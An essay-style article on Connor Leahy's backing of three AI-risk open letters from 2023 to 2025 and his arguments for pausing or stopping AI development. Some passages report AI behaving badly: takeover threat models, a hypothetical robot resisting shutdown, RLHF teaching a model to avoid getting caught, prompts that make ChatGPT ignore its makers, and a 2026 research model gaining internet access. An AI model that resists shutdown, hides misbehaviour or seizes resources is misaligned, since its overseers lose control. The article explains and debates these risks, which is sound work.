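# Connor Leahy's support for AI risk open letters, 2023 to 2025

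## What did the three texts ask for, and which did Leahy sign?

Connor Leahy is a German-American AI researcher and entrepreneur who campaigns for a halt to the development of AI systems that surpass human abilities. In 2019, while still a student, he built a setup in his dormitory room to train a model similar to GPT-2, OpenAI's text generator, which the company had at first declined to release in full. In July 2020 he, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded EleutherAI to reproduce OpenAI's larger GPT-3 and give the result away. Its GPT-J-6B, released in June 2021, was then the largest open-source model of that kind. In March 2022 Leahy co-founded Conjecture, a company for research on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), and was its chief executive until 2026. In March 2026 he announced that Conjecture was winding down and that he was joining ControlAI, a nonprofit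 that campaigns against the risk of human extinction from superintelligence, as its US director. He had previously advised ControlAI.

Between March 2023 and October 2025, two nonprofits published three short texts about the dangers of advanced AI and invited people to sign them. The Future of Life Institute, whose founders include the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, published the first and third. The Center for AI Safety, in San Francisco, published the second. Leahy signed the first two and publicly endorsed the third. The requests differ enough that someone could agree with one and reject another.

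### The pause letter, March 2023

The first text, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), is dated 22 March, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model. The letter called on "all AI labs" to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be "public and verifiable" and cover every key actor. If the labs could not arrange this quickly, the letter said, governments should "step in and institute a moratorium", meaning a mandatory halt.

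The halt was narrower than headlines suggested. It applied only to training, the stage in which a model learns from data, and only for models more powerful than GPT-4. Companies could keep selling and refining their existing models. Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) repeated that the call did not imply a ban on all AI research or on the use of systems already on the market.

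The letter Leahy signed differs slightly from its FAQ. The letter asks for a pause of "at least" six months, covering models "more powerful" than GPT-4, while the FAQ describes a pause of six months, covering models "larger" than GPT-4. Power is vaguer than size, which an inspector could in principle measure. Kahn (2023) pointed out in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, on the day the news broke, that the letter did not define power or explain how anyone would verify the pause. The institute suggested using the amount of computation in a training run as a stand-in for power. It also stated that the FAQ's answers did not necessarily reflect the views of the signatories.

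That phrase has some importance because the letter set out a demanding plan for the pause. Labs and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, overseen by outside auditors, that would make any system following them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Six months is very little time for that, so a signatory who doubted that such protocols would exist by September 2023 could read the letter as support for a longer pause.

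The rest of the letter is a list of things for developers and policymakers to build in parallel:

- regulators dedicated to AI, and tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power
- watermarks to tell synthetic material from real
- auditing and certification, and liability for harm that AI causes
- public money for safety research, and institutions to cope with economic and political disruption

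The stated reasons were just as mixed: propaganda, the loss of fulfilling jobs, nonhuman minds that might one day replace people, and the "loss of control of our civilization". A footnote lists human cloning, changes to the human germline, gain-of-function research (experiments that can make a pathogen more dangerous) and eugenics as precedents for stopping a technology.

More than 1,100 people had signed by 29 March, according to Kahn. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported more than 1,800 signatures two days later, and the Future of Life Institute has since reported a total of 31,810.

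Leahy was on the list of signatories from the start. Kahn named him in the second paragraph of the report of 29 March, as chief executive of Conjecture, next to Emad Mostaque of the image-generation company Stability AI. The trade site EMSNow's *Open Letter from Technologists with Plea to Pause AI Training* reprinted the top of the list, with "Connor Leahy, CEO, Conjecture" between Mostaque and Tallinn. The institute at first posted names without checking them all, and the list briefly included Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, who had not signed. An early listing is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, but Leahy's signature is not in doubt, because he went on to defend the letter in public.

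### The extinction statement, May 2023

The Center for AI Safety released the second text, the *Statement on AI Risk*, on 30 May 2023. It is a single sentence, which says that reducing the danger of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", like pandemics, nuclear war and other threats to whole societies.

The single-sentence statement requires no particular action and contains no policy, deadline or estimate of how likely extinction is. The reason, according to the organisers' short preface, is that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and the statement was meant to make that easier. It was also meant to create "common knowledge", meaning that people who held this view would know that others held it too. David Krueger, then a professor at Cambridge, had proposed a single sentence instead of a longer letter so that more people could agree to it.

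More people could agree to the extinction statement than to the pause letter. IT Brew (2023) counted over 350 scientists, researchers and executives among its signers, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Fortune (2023) noted on the day of its release that many of the leading signers had not signed the pause letter. Sam Altman of OpenAI had complained that the earlier letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", an objection that did not apply to the extinction statement because it did not mention a pause. Meta's leaders did not sign, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

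The statement is so broad that Altman and Leahy could both sign it in good conscience, even though Altman ran the company that had built GPT-4 and Leahy had asked him and everyone else not to train anything more powerful for at least six months. Leahy's signature is good evidence that he regarded extinction as a serious risk, but almost no evidence of which policies he supported.

Leahy's signature on the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* (2023) is the best documented. The Center reported that it had verified signatories through email or personal contact, a stricter procedure than the one the pause letter started with. The statement, as archived on 31 May, one day after its release, lists him as "CEO, Conjecture" under "Other Notable Figures" rather than "AI Scientists". Two colleagues are listed directly below him: Chris Scammell, Conjecture's chief operating officer, and Andrea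 Miotti, its head of strategy, who later founded ControlAI. The AI news site The Decoder also named Leahy as a signatory in its report on the statement.

### The superintelligence statement, October 2025

Silicon Valley did not heed the first letter's call for a pause, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025), which covered a new call from the same institute. The Future of Life Institute's newsletter *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* gives the new call's release date as 22 October 2025.

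The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The prohibition would stay in force until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and also "strong public buy-in".

The organisers define superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This threshold is much higher than the pause letter's, which was based on GPT-4, an existing product, and it describes a capability that developers were aiming for. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's launch release, now dated 2026 on its website, requires only that the AI outperform all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, so a ban using that definition would take effect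 sooner.

The statement does not specify who would impose the prohibition, who would decide that a consensus is broad enough, or how to measure buy-in. It is hard to see who apart from governments could impose it. The institute published a US poll alongside the statement. According to Fortune (2025), 64% of adults agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is provably safe and controllable, and 5% supported the unregulated status quo. So the second condition, buy-in, was some way from being met when the statement appeared.

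Supporters of the text disagreed about what to call its request. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed it, described it in Hardin's release as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. The Center for AI Safety called it a moratorium in its newsletter. Russell's description is softer, but the text calls for a "prohibition", which would stop development until there is evidence of safety.

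Signatures grew much faster than in 2023. Fortune reported more than 1,000 at launch, and the Future of Life Institute had almost 65,000 by the end of the month. A later count on the statement's page was 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. By 2026 the institute's website showed 134,015. These totals can't be fairly compared with the about 350 names on the extinction statement, because the institute invited the general public to sign.

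Leahy endorsed the superintelligence statement in a public post, but it is less clear whether he also signed it. Hardin's release names more than twenty supporters, including Geoffrey Hinton and Prince Harry, but not Leahy. His absence proves little, since the release featured the most famous names and anyone could add theirs on the website. It would be surprising if he had refused to sign. But the lists for both 2023 texts include his name and job, while the evidence for this one is his post, so "endorsed" is more accurate than "signed".

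He did sign a further appeal, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked for agreed limits on AI. Its *Individual Signatories* lists him among the initial signatories, again as chief executive of Conjecture. It also lists Miotti, by then head of ControlAI.

### The requests side by side

| Text | What would stop | For how long, or until when | Who would act | Leahy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | AI labs, or governments if the labs did not act quickly | Signed |
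| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Nothing | No time or condition | No one in particular | Signed |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public buy-in | No one in particular; in practice governments | Endorsed in public |

*New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), places the 2025 text between the other two, so the table does not show a steady escalation from a pause to a ban. On this reading, the 2025 text is more prescriptive than a statement that only names a priority, but it does not call for a pause in AI development now. A company could keep training ordinary models and would have to stop only when a project had a substantial chance of producing superintelligence. The pause letter asked labs to stop training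 any model more powerful than GPT-4 immediately, though Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time.

The 2025 prohibition is far more drastic than the pause letter if superintelligence is a few years off, because the ban has no end date and the pause was to last six months. If superintelligence is decades off, the pause letter was the bigger demand, because the prohibition would barely restrict developers for a long time.

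Mowshowitz declined to sign the pause letter, which he thought deeply flawed, but signed the other two texts. Altman made the same choices on the 2023 texts. Leahy was in a smaller group that signed all three, along with Russell, Mostaque and the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio.

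## How did Leahy defend a six-month pause?

Leahy made most of his public case for the pause letter in an interview with Fox News the week the letter came out. He argued that AI developers do not understand the systems they build, and that larger systems will be more powerful and harder to control. He said the few companies building them should therefore stop running bigger experiments and work on "reliable, bounded AI systems" instead. He wanted them to stop now because he thought it would be too late once the danger was obvious.

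The danger Leahy meant was human extinction. He did not mention propaganda or lost jobs, which the letter also raised, or disinformation, which Fox News gave as one reason for the pause. His argument therefore avoids a common objection. Zvi Mowshowitz, who collected reactions in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, reported that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked whether the same reasoning would have stopped the printing press, radio and the internet, since terrible people could misuse those too. It might have if misuse were the only concern, but Leahy worried that the makers of AI do not know how their product works, whereas printers understood their presses.

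### Programs that nobody wrote

He explained that claim more fully to the CNN anchor Christiane Amanpour on PBS's *Amanpour and Company* on 2 May 2023. He said that programmers write ordinary software line by line, whereas AI developers collect examples of what they want and a supercomputer adjusts billions of numbers until the resulting program produces it. Leahy compared this to breeding bacteria that make better milk, because the breeder keeps the good strains without knowing what all the genes do. He also compared the numbers to knobs on a box, where the computer finds a setting that works but nobody can say what the knobs mean.

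Leahy explained why he thought this mattered for control in two podcasts from the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter. In one, *Connor Leahy on AI Safety and Why the World is Fragile* (2023), recorded before the letter, he described a small experiment at Conjecture with two of OpenAI's GPT models. When researchers asked for a random number, the first model spread its probabilities fairly smoothly, with 42 a little more likely than the rest, while the second put almost all its probability on two numbers. Leahy did not believe anyone at OpenAI had intended this. He said the quirk was harmless and newer models no longer had it, but it made him wonder what else training had put into the models unnoticed.

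In the second podcast, the Future of Life Institute's *Connor Leahy on the State of AI and Alignment Research* (20 April 2023), Leahy criticized reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which raters approve or reject a model's answers and training makes the approved kind more likely. If a rater rejects an answer that threatens a user, he argued, the model may learn not to threaten users, not to get caught threatening them, or to use fewer full stops, and the developers cannot tell which.

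These examples are good evidence that developers in early 2023 could not read a model's aims from its numbers. They are weaker evidence that larger models would be harder to control, since a larger model might also follow instructions better. The podcast's host, Gus Docker, raised a similar point when he asked whether Microsoft's erratic Bing chatbot was less aligned than ChatGPT. Leahy told the Future of Life Institute that it was not less aligned in the ways he cared about. He compared better behaviour in some situations to hiding a file of passwords two folders deep, which stops a few intruders but does not make the file secure.

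Leahy did not define "bounded" for Fox News. The word probably refers to cognitive emulation, Conjecture's research programme, which he discussed on a podcast episode that Cognitive Revolution rebroadcast as *Connor Leahy on AGI, GPT-4, and Cognitive Emulation w/ FLI Podcast*. The programme aims, roughly, to build AI that solves problems in human-like ways, so that people can follow its reasoning and know its limits. If so, Leahy was asking the rest of the field to take up the problem his company worked on. He had a commercial interest in that, though a founder who simply believed in the approach would have given the same advice.

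### Too early or too late

Fox News asked whether this was the critical moment to rein in the technology. Leahy answered that people can react to an exponential only too early or too late.

Suppose that some measure of AI capability grows exponentially, doubling every six months, and becomes dangerous at a certain level. Eighteen months before it gets there, it is at an eighth of that level, which looks comfortable. Anyone who waits until it reaches half has only six months left to persuade companies, write rules and check that everyone obeys them. Nobody knows where the dangerous level is, so stopping at exactly the right moment would take luck, and it is better to stop too early than too late.

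Leahy had further reasons to expect little warning. In January he predicted that the standard measure of a model's progress in training would keep improving smoothly while new abilities appeared suddenly. In April Docker asked whether growth might soon flatten for lack of data or computing power. Leahy saw no reason to expect that, since his rule was to predict that whatever had just happened would happen again. He also told the Future of Life Institute that he expected the world to end before more than 10% of the cars on the street were autonomous.

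Most people who supported the letter did not need to believe that a next-generation model was likely to threaten humanity. Mowshowitz thought it was unlikely, but he accepted much the same argument about timing, that people who want to coordinate later should start while it still seems too early. This is a good argument against anyone who demands proof of danger before acting.

The exponential argument does not justify a six-month pause. A pause of that length can delay later progress by six months at most, wherever on the curve it falls. Mowshowitz expected a much shorter delay, because the companies could keep gathering data and improving their methods, then train a better GPT-5 six months later. The argument could also be made at any time about anything that grows, so it needs separate evidence that the dangerous level is near. Leahy told Fox News that "we're not too far" from that level,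 but he gave no estimate.

Acting too early is the better mistake only if it does little harm. To argue that it would, Leahy relied on the small number of companies involved. He stressed to Fox News that the pause concerned only the handful of companies trying to build "God-like systems as quickly as possible". Mowshowitz counted at most four organisations that could train anything beyond GPT-4 in the following six months. In April, Leahy ranked OpenAI clearly first, with Anthropic and Google DeepMind behind it, and put the chance that one of these three would build transformative AI at 70% or 80% if nothing changed.

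Still, a false alarm can do harm even if it stops only four companies. Leopold Aschenbrenner, another writer whose reaction Mowshowitz collected, feared that calling for a pause in 2023 would be crying wolf and make later alarms less effective. Leahy did not address this concern in his interviews that spring.

### Altman's own warnings

Leahy quoted Sam Altman, the head of the company that had built GPT-4, to show that the letter's supporters were not alone in fearing extinction. Altman had written on his blog in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Early in 2023 he told the media outlet StrictlyVC that the worst case was "lights out for all of us".

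Altman was a good witness to choose. He wrote the first warning some months before he and others founded OpenAI, when he had no such product to sell. That counts against the objection, often made, that these warnings are advertising meant to make a product sound powerful by calling it dangerous. A company seeking customers and lenient regulators also has obvious reasons to avoid mentioning human extinction.

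But the quotations prove only that Altman took the possibility seriously. In the second he described a worst case, and in neither did he say how probable it was. Leahy's wording for Fox News was stronger. He said that "the risk is human extinction" and attributed this claim to the developers themselves. Altman also did not conclude from his warnings that OpenAI should stop. Someone can believe that a technology might kill everyone and still think that a careful company should build it before a careless one does.

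The letter quoted OpenAI's statement that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced projects to limit how fast they increased their computing power. The letter said that point had come. OpenAI had already granted that a slowdown might be right one day, so the dispute was only about timing.

Leahy discussed Altman again in July, on a panel that Amanpour chaired for PBS's *Amanpour and Company* (2023). By then Altman had told the US Congress that the technology could "go quite wrong". Leahy agreed and thanked him for being unusually clear about the risks, but advised viewers to watch "the hands, not the mouth". He said he did not know how Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic or Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind would explain why they kept building AI if they saw the danger. He guessed that they might think AI less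 dangerous than he did, or not dangerous yet. Both guesses are plausible, and both weaken his use in March of Altman's warnings, because a person who holds either view can repeat those warnings and still reject the pause.

### Would six months have been enough?

Leahy wanted the pause to last longer than six months. "I personally push for longer", he told PBS in May. According to Mowshowitz, Leahy said when he signed the letter that he did not agree with everything in it but considered it a good reality check.

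Leahy therefore saw six months as a minimum. When Amanpour asked about regulation, he first proposed that the British Parliament and the US Congress make the AI companies testify under oath about how risky their work was. He also welcomed her suggestion of an intergovernmental laboratory modelled on CERN, the European particle physics centre. He didn't know whether anyone could put the genie back in the bottle, but he thought it would be necessary "to some degree".

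Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long argued that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, agreed that six months was too short and refused to sign. Mowshowitz reported that Yudkowsky, in an article for Time, called the letter a step in the right direction and was glad others were signing it, but thought the pause woefully insufficient and asked for far more. Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares signed the letter, though he too preferred the Time article.

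People who thought AI was dangerous and the letter asked for too little still disagreed about whether to sign it. Yudkowsky didn't sign because he considered the request much too small. Leahy and Soares were willing to support a move in the right direction and say separately that they wanted more, which was easier because the letter asked for a pause of "at least" six months. Signing added Leahy's name to a list that newspapers were counting. But the list showed none of his reservations, whereas it was clear that Yudkowsky wanted more than six months.

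### China, realism and idle chips

Leahy's Fox News interview included another article's headline with the objection that China would overtake the United States. He did not respond to it there, but he had addressed it in January, when Docker asked him in a Future of Life Institute interview whether a slowdown by the leading companies would just hand the lead to less scrupulous ones. Leahy said that China was not relevant at all, and that the idea that it was had become "a terrible meme". He said China's bureaucracy and ideology made it one of the worst places in the world to do science, and that many of its best researchers left for America. He also said that the leaders of second-tier American companies did not want to kill everybody either, and that they would obey their government.

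After the letter, Leahy repeated that Chinese companies were "really far behind" and added that China's plan to make its own advanced chips was failing. This is a reasonable defense of a six-month pause in 2023, but a poor defense of the longer pause he wanted, because even a large lead shrinks if the leader stops for years. Leahy partly conceded this in January, when he said that China would matter if dangerous AI took longer to arrive than he expected.

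Geoffrey Hinton, a deep-learning pioneer who had just left Google so that he could speak about the dangers of AI, called a pause "utterly unrealistic" in May 2023. He had not signed the letter, though Amanpour had suggested to Leahy that he might have. Leahy did not answer Hinton's objection in his interviews with her. His closest response came when she asked why the call for a pause had achieved nothing. He said that many people were uninformed, and that people in the field wrongly assumed that nothing could be done and that the public did not care.

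Leahy had been little more optimistic than Hinton. In January he said he did not expect humanity to rise to the challenge and was "very skeptical" of governments trying to slow AI down, since they were likely to make a mess of it. A few laboratories seemed easier to coordinate than the US government, and the letter likewise appealed to labs before governments. By May, with no pause in sight, Leahy was putting more of his hope in governments.

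A more technical objection is that the first training run after a pause might produce a sudden leap in capability, because chips would keep improving and companies could keep buying them in the meantime. Mowshowitz thought this "hardware overhang" was unimportant over six months but a real problem over a much longer period. The objection therefore applies more strongly to the longer pause Leahy wanted than to the six-month pause in the letter he signed, and he did not answer it.

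### No joint pause

On 31 March, two days after the letter became news, Sundar Pichai of Google declined to commit to a pause (Mollman, 2023, *Google CEO won’t commit to pausing A.I. development*). When Amanpour interviewed Leahy on 2 May, she already treated the call as a failure. In September, when the six months were up, *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023) reported that companies and consumers had only accelerated their adoption of AI. The letter had sought a halt to training rather than adoption, but the labs had not agreed on a joint halt and no government had imposed one.

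In August 2026, three years after the letter, Axios reported that OpenAI was pausing some reinforcement learning for two weeks. OpenAI explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI made both decisions on its own, whereas the letter had asked for a joint halt.

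## Why did Leahy say that warnings and partial measures were not enough?

Leahy signed the extinction statement in May 2023, as did Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, the heads of the three companies he most wanted to stop. He welcomed their signatures. In *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI should be a global*, a report for the Australian broadcaster ABC, Vincent quoted Leahy as saying that the statement "shows that it is common knowledge" that the threats from AI are real. Leahy added that people in the industry had also said they wanted regulation, so "we now just have to act".

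Leahy explained what action he wanted, and why, in *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?*, an interview that Spencer Greenberg released on his podcast, Clearer Thinking, on 22 June 2023.

### From intelligence to extinction

Leahy's argument starts with the claim that humans, rather than chimpanzees, control the planet because their intelligence lets them build technology and reshape their surroundings. He saw no reason why machine intelligence should stop at the human level. Brains are limited in size and run on about 20 watts, while computers are faster, have more memory and run programs that are easy to copy.

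A very intelligent system that pursues almost any goal will do better with more energy, knowledge and resources. People use those resources too, and they might interfere. Leahy therefore expected such a system to disempower people without hating them, much as people who build a hydroelectric dam will flood an ant colony in the valley.

Greenberg raised the usual objection that someone could turn the machine off. Leahy's old answer was that a robot told to fetch coffee as fast as possible would stop anyone from pressing its off button, because it could not fetch the coffee if it were off. His new answer was that nobody would try to turn AI off, because companies' valuations depended on putting it everywhere and hobbyists were running open-source models on their own computers.

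Greenberg then asked whether a really intelligent machine would understand that nobody wanted a murder for a coffee. Leahy agreed that it might well understand, but doubted it would care. He said ChatGPT could already explain its makers' intentions quite well, yet users could still get it to ignore those intentions with the right prompt.

The weakest step in the argument is from "resources are useful" to "everybody dies", and Greenberg pressed Leahy on it several times. Most people who want money do not kill for it, because they also want other things. Leahy granted this. He said that people usually settle for what they get after a limited effort and that most dislike hurting others, but that nobody knows how to build these human traits into a machine. He expected AI systems to be more like speedrunners, who devote enormous effort to finishing a video game a little faster, because developers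 train AI to get the highest score it can.

This is a good reason to worry, but it assumes that training for high scores produces a system that pursues some goal without limit. Training on many different tasks, including obeying instructions, might not produce such a system. Leahy conceded that someone could "build a lazy AI" and said only that nobody knew how. His argument makes a better case that developers cannot rule out a catastrophe than that they should expect one.

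Leahy disliked giving concrete scenarios, because critics would find a flaw in one detail and dismiss the whole danger. He asked Greenberg to imagine a thousand copies of the mathematician John von Neumann that never slept, had no mercy and had orders to make as much money as possible. Greenberg suggested considering in stages whether they could make a billion dollars, spend it on another 100,000 copies, and have those build an army of drones. Each step seemed plausible to him. Leahy's argument did not depend on that one chain of events, which could be improbable as a whole even if each step was plausible. He compared the situation to playing a chess champion, whose moves he could not predict but who would certainly beat him.

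The technology he had in mind already existed in a crude form. AutoGPT, a program released that spring, ran GPT-4 in a loop so that it could set itself tasks, search the web, save notes and decide what to do next. The version Leahy tried came with the example goal of making as much money as possible. He tried it on cancer research and thought it too primitive to be dangerous, but he said systems of this type were "the way I expect the world to end".

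### Taking away the keys

Listeners could reject all of this and still accept Leahy's political conclusion, because he based it on what AI developers believed. If the head of a company thinks its work has a 10 or 20 percent chance of wiping out humanity and carries on, Leahy's response was "You're drunk, no driving for you". He argued that a small group was exposing everyone to a risk that the public did not want, and that its members could not agree to stop. He told Clearer Thinking that dealing with this was exactly what governments were for.

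The argument is attractive because developers can't dismiss it as someone else's alarmism. But it requires developers who hold such estimates, and Leahy did not name any in the interview. The best candidate is Amodei. That autumn, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, noted that Amodei had implied a figure between 10 and 25 percent on a podcast but had not made clear what period or conditions it applied to.

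Unlike a drunk driver, a developer can also make the excuse that a less careful rival will do the same thing anyway. Leahy dismissed this, saying that people could "just not do it". His appeal to government was a better answer, because a law removes the excuse for every company it binds.

Leahy did not think that research at his own company, Conjecture, would be enough either, because even if cognitive emulation worked, the resulting system would not be aligned. He said that an aligned system would refuse a request to shoot its user in the foot and bring flowers instead, whereas a system like Conjecture's would take off the whole leg. He called such systems "proto-aligned". They could do a lot of useful work for careful owners, but anyone who stole one could remove the safety measures, so owners would have to guard them like state secrets.

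### What everyone knows that everyone knows

At the end of the interview, Greenberg asked what ordinary people could do. Leahy advised them to take the danger seriously and to say so to friends and to their representatives. He thought persuading one politician in private would not achieve much, because political coordination depends on common knowledge. The politician has to know that the public sees the danger, and the public has to know that the politician knows. Leahy wanted to be able to walk into any pub, mention AI and hear people say that politicians had to act immediately.

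The Center for AI Safety had also meant the extinction statement to create common knowledge. In its announcement, *Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs top academics*, the Center said it hoped to move the subject further into the Overton window, the range of positions people can take in public without seeming extreme.

In his comment to ABC, Leahy himself connected the statement with common knowledge, though he seems to have meant only that the danger was widely accepted. He did not say that he had signed it to help politicians and the public see each other's concern, although that is easy to infer.

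Even if the statement had fully succeeded, it would have fallen well short of Leahy's goal. It told readers what experts feared, while he wanted the whole public to know about the danger and to know that AI development "can be stopped and that we should stop it". Altman and Amodei had agreed to the warning, but not to the claim that development can and should be stopped.

Leahy also did not want to wait for a disaster before acting. Greenberg suggested that smaller accidents might prompt governments to act before the worst happened. Leahy thought it immoral to hope for deaths, and doubted that they would have that effect. Experts had warned of a pandemic for 20 years, he said, and people still reacted to COVID far too late. He argued that someone would have to do the political work after an accident anyway, so they might as well begin before it.

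### The next couple of years

Leahy told Clearer Thinking that several outcomes were possible in "the next couple of years". AI agents might become so powerful so fast that everybody died. Progress might slow down, or governments might take control of it. Or some laboratories might build proto-aligned systems, possibly along with a slowdown. In that case people would survive only as long as nobody leaked the systems or released them as open source.

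As of December 2026, three and a half years later, neither outcome has happened. OpenAI halted some of its training for short periods in 2026, but no government has taken control of the field or imposed a general slowdown.

The third forecast is harder to judge. Today's models seem much like the ones Leahy described: they do useful work, mostly follow instructions and can do harm for people who want it. But companies have released many capable models for anyone to download, and humanity has survived. Either these models are not yet what he meant, or he was wrong about what a leak would do. He gave no test to determine which is true, so the forecast is nearly impossible to refute.

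Leahy's simpler prediction in the same interview, that every two years would bring at least as much progress as the previous two, has held up better. Agents that work on the same principle as AutoGPT are now ordinary tools for programmers. In January 2024, he gave a wider range for the danger itself in TIME's *To Stop AI Killing Us All, First Regulate Deepfakes*. "We might have one year, two years, five years", he said, and he did not think there were ten. The one-year and two-year dates have passed, and the ten-year date is in 2034.

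### "Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy"

In the autumn of 2023, Leahy criticized people who mostly agreed with him. On 24 October, he and "Gabe" (probably Gabriel Alfour, a co-founder of Conjecture) published an essay called *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*. The British government was about to hold its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, and London Futurists' *The shocking problem of superintelligence* introduced Leahy as one of the hundred or so people who would attend.

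They had talked about pauses with investors, politicians and members of the AI safety community, and had kept hearing the same reasoning. People told them that it would be great if progress towards AGI (AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work) stopped, but that this was not feasible, and that anyone who asked for it would look extreme and lose influence over feasible measures. These people thought it was better to ask only for feasible measures and keep quiet about the rest, without saying anything outright false.

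Leahy and Gabe called this lying. In their view, anyone who hides a belief in a way that predictably misleads others is lying, whatever the intention. They meant the belief that "in a saner world" all AGI progress would already have stopped, and that otherwise there was "more than a 10% chance we all die". They also thought the tactic was self-defeating, because people who favoured a stop made it seem extreme by not saying so. They replied "YOU ARE the Overton window" to those who felt stuck in it.

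Their main example was the responsible scaling policy, or RSP, an AI developer's commitment to add safeguards, or stop, when its models reach stated levels of dangerous capability. Anthropic had just adopted one. Leahy and Gabe complained that safety researchers praised these policies loudly but mentioned their wish for a stop quietly or not at all. They said this let Amodei present a moratorium as the extreme end of an extreme position, and let companies tell politicians there was an acceptable way to keep scaling. They accused Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who had helped develop the idea of RSPs, of the "loudest silence".

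In the essay, Leahy and Gabe do not criticise the pause letter or the extinction statement, and they count it as progress that academics and technology executives were now discussing extinction. But they complain that very few people consistently call for a stop, without mentioning the thousands who signed the pause letter. They name Yudkowsky, who had refused to sign that letter, and Soares, who had signed it, as the two people who call for a stop most clearly. They evidently did not consider a temporary pause the same as a stop, and their demand went beyond the letters.

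### Second best, or dishonest?

Many readers objected to the word "lying". One wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that a person who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15, because it is more likely to pass, as long as they don't hide their preference for $20. Another reader made the same point about people who support partial cuts in nuclear weapons without mentioning each time that world peace would be better.

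These readers are right about the ordinary meaning of the word. In a follow-up, *On lies and liars*, one of the essay's two authors defined a lie as anything that predictably makes people more wrong about the world or about the speaker's beliefs. That covers accidents, and even honest people who repeat what their group has persuaded them of. The definition fits oddly with the essay's charge of "lying for personal gain", which is about motives. The follow-up was more persuasive on the consequences of lying. Its author argued that it was hard to admit how dangerous the race to superintelligence was, mainly because people's true opinions "are not common knowledge". This argument explicitly connected the demand for honesty to the theory of coordination that Leahy had described in June.

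An animal advocate objected that social movements succeed by compromising and starting from what people already accept. Someone answered that AI was different because campaigners were only asking people not to kill everyone, including themselves. This is a weak reply, because compromise can still be the easier way to reach a goal that matters enormously. A better answer was that a movement can use both compromisers and radicals, and that open radicals may make moderate proposals easier to accept. That supports Leahy's bluntness, but it doesn't show that everyone else should be as blunt.

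The most damaging reply was that many of the accused might not hold the belief at all. One commenter answered Leahy and Gabe with rough personal estimates of the chance of catastrophe:

| What happens | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Overall estimate | 35% |
| The US president orders a pause in scaling in 2024 | 25% |
| A good regulator enforces something like RSPs from 2024 | 5% |
| Countries together halt all AI progress, including chips, for ten years or more | 3% |

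The commenter warned that the numbers were not well considered, but someone who held them could be more frightened than the essay required and still honestly prefer regulation to a simple pause. Another commenter doubted the 5 percent. It was unclear what would make such a policy trigger a stop in time, and a company near the limit could always say that pausing alone would achieve nothing. Calling one side liars does not help resolve this disagreement about what would work.

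The essay was right about some people, though. A commenter who had interviewed people in AI policy for a grant evaluation guessed that many were more worried about AI taking over than about AI-designed bioweapons, but talked about bioweapons because politicians found them easier to believe. Others pointed to a US Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, where a senator quoted Altman's old warning about the end of humanity and then turned to jobs. Altman talked about jobs too, until another witness, Gary Marcus, remarked that this was not Altman's worst fear. Altman then said that he feared causing "significant harm to the world". He did not keep his fear secret, since he signed a statement about extinction two weeks later, but he was vaguer with the senators than with the public.

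### Christiano's answer

On the day the essay appeared, Christiano, who had supposedly been silent, published *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023). He wrote that "the safest action in an ideal world would be pausing immediately", until developers were better prepared. In a reply to Leahy and Gabe, he said that he had written the piece a week earlier because several people had asked for his views, and that he had never hidden them.

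He backed RSPs anyway. He thought a lasting global pause that also covered chip production would reduce the risk further, but it would be costly and seemed unlikely without clearer evidence of danger. A pause in the West alone might make things worse, because chips would accumulate and development might move to countries with laxer rules. He thought very good RSPs could perhaps cut the risk tenfold, though he later said this assumed international regulation. He did not consider voluntary policies a substitute for law, and thought a competent state would regulate immediately.

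Christiano also conceded much of the complaint about RSPs, including that Anthropic's tests were rough and that its own board approved any changes to its policy. He thought it reasonable to say that a private company running a 1 percent risk of extinction was not "responsible", and suggested that the name might be wrong. Three days later, Holden Karnofsky published his own position in *We're Not Ready* (Karnofsky, 2023). Karnofsky had co-founded Open Philanthropy, the funder that the essay had singled out. He wrote that transformative AI could come soon and that the world was not prepared for it. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

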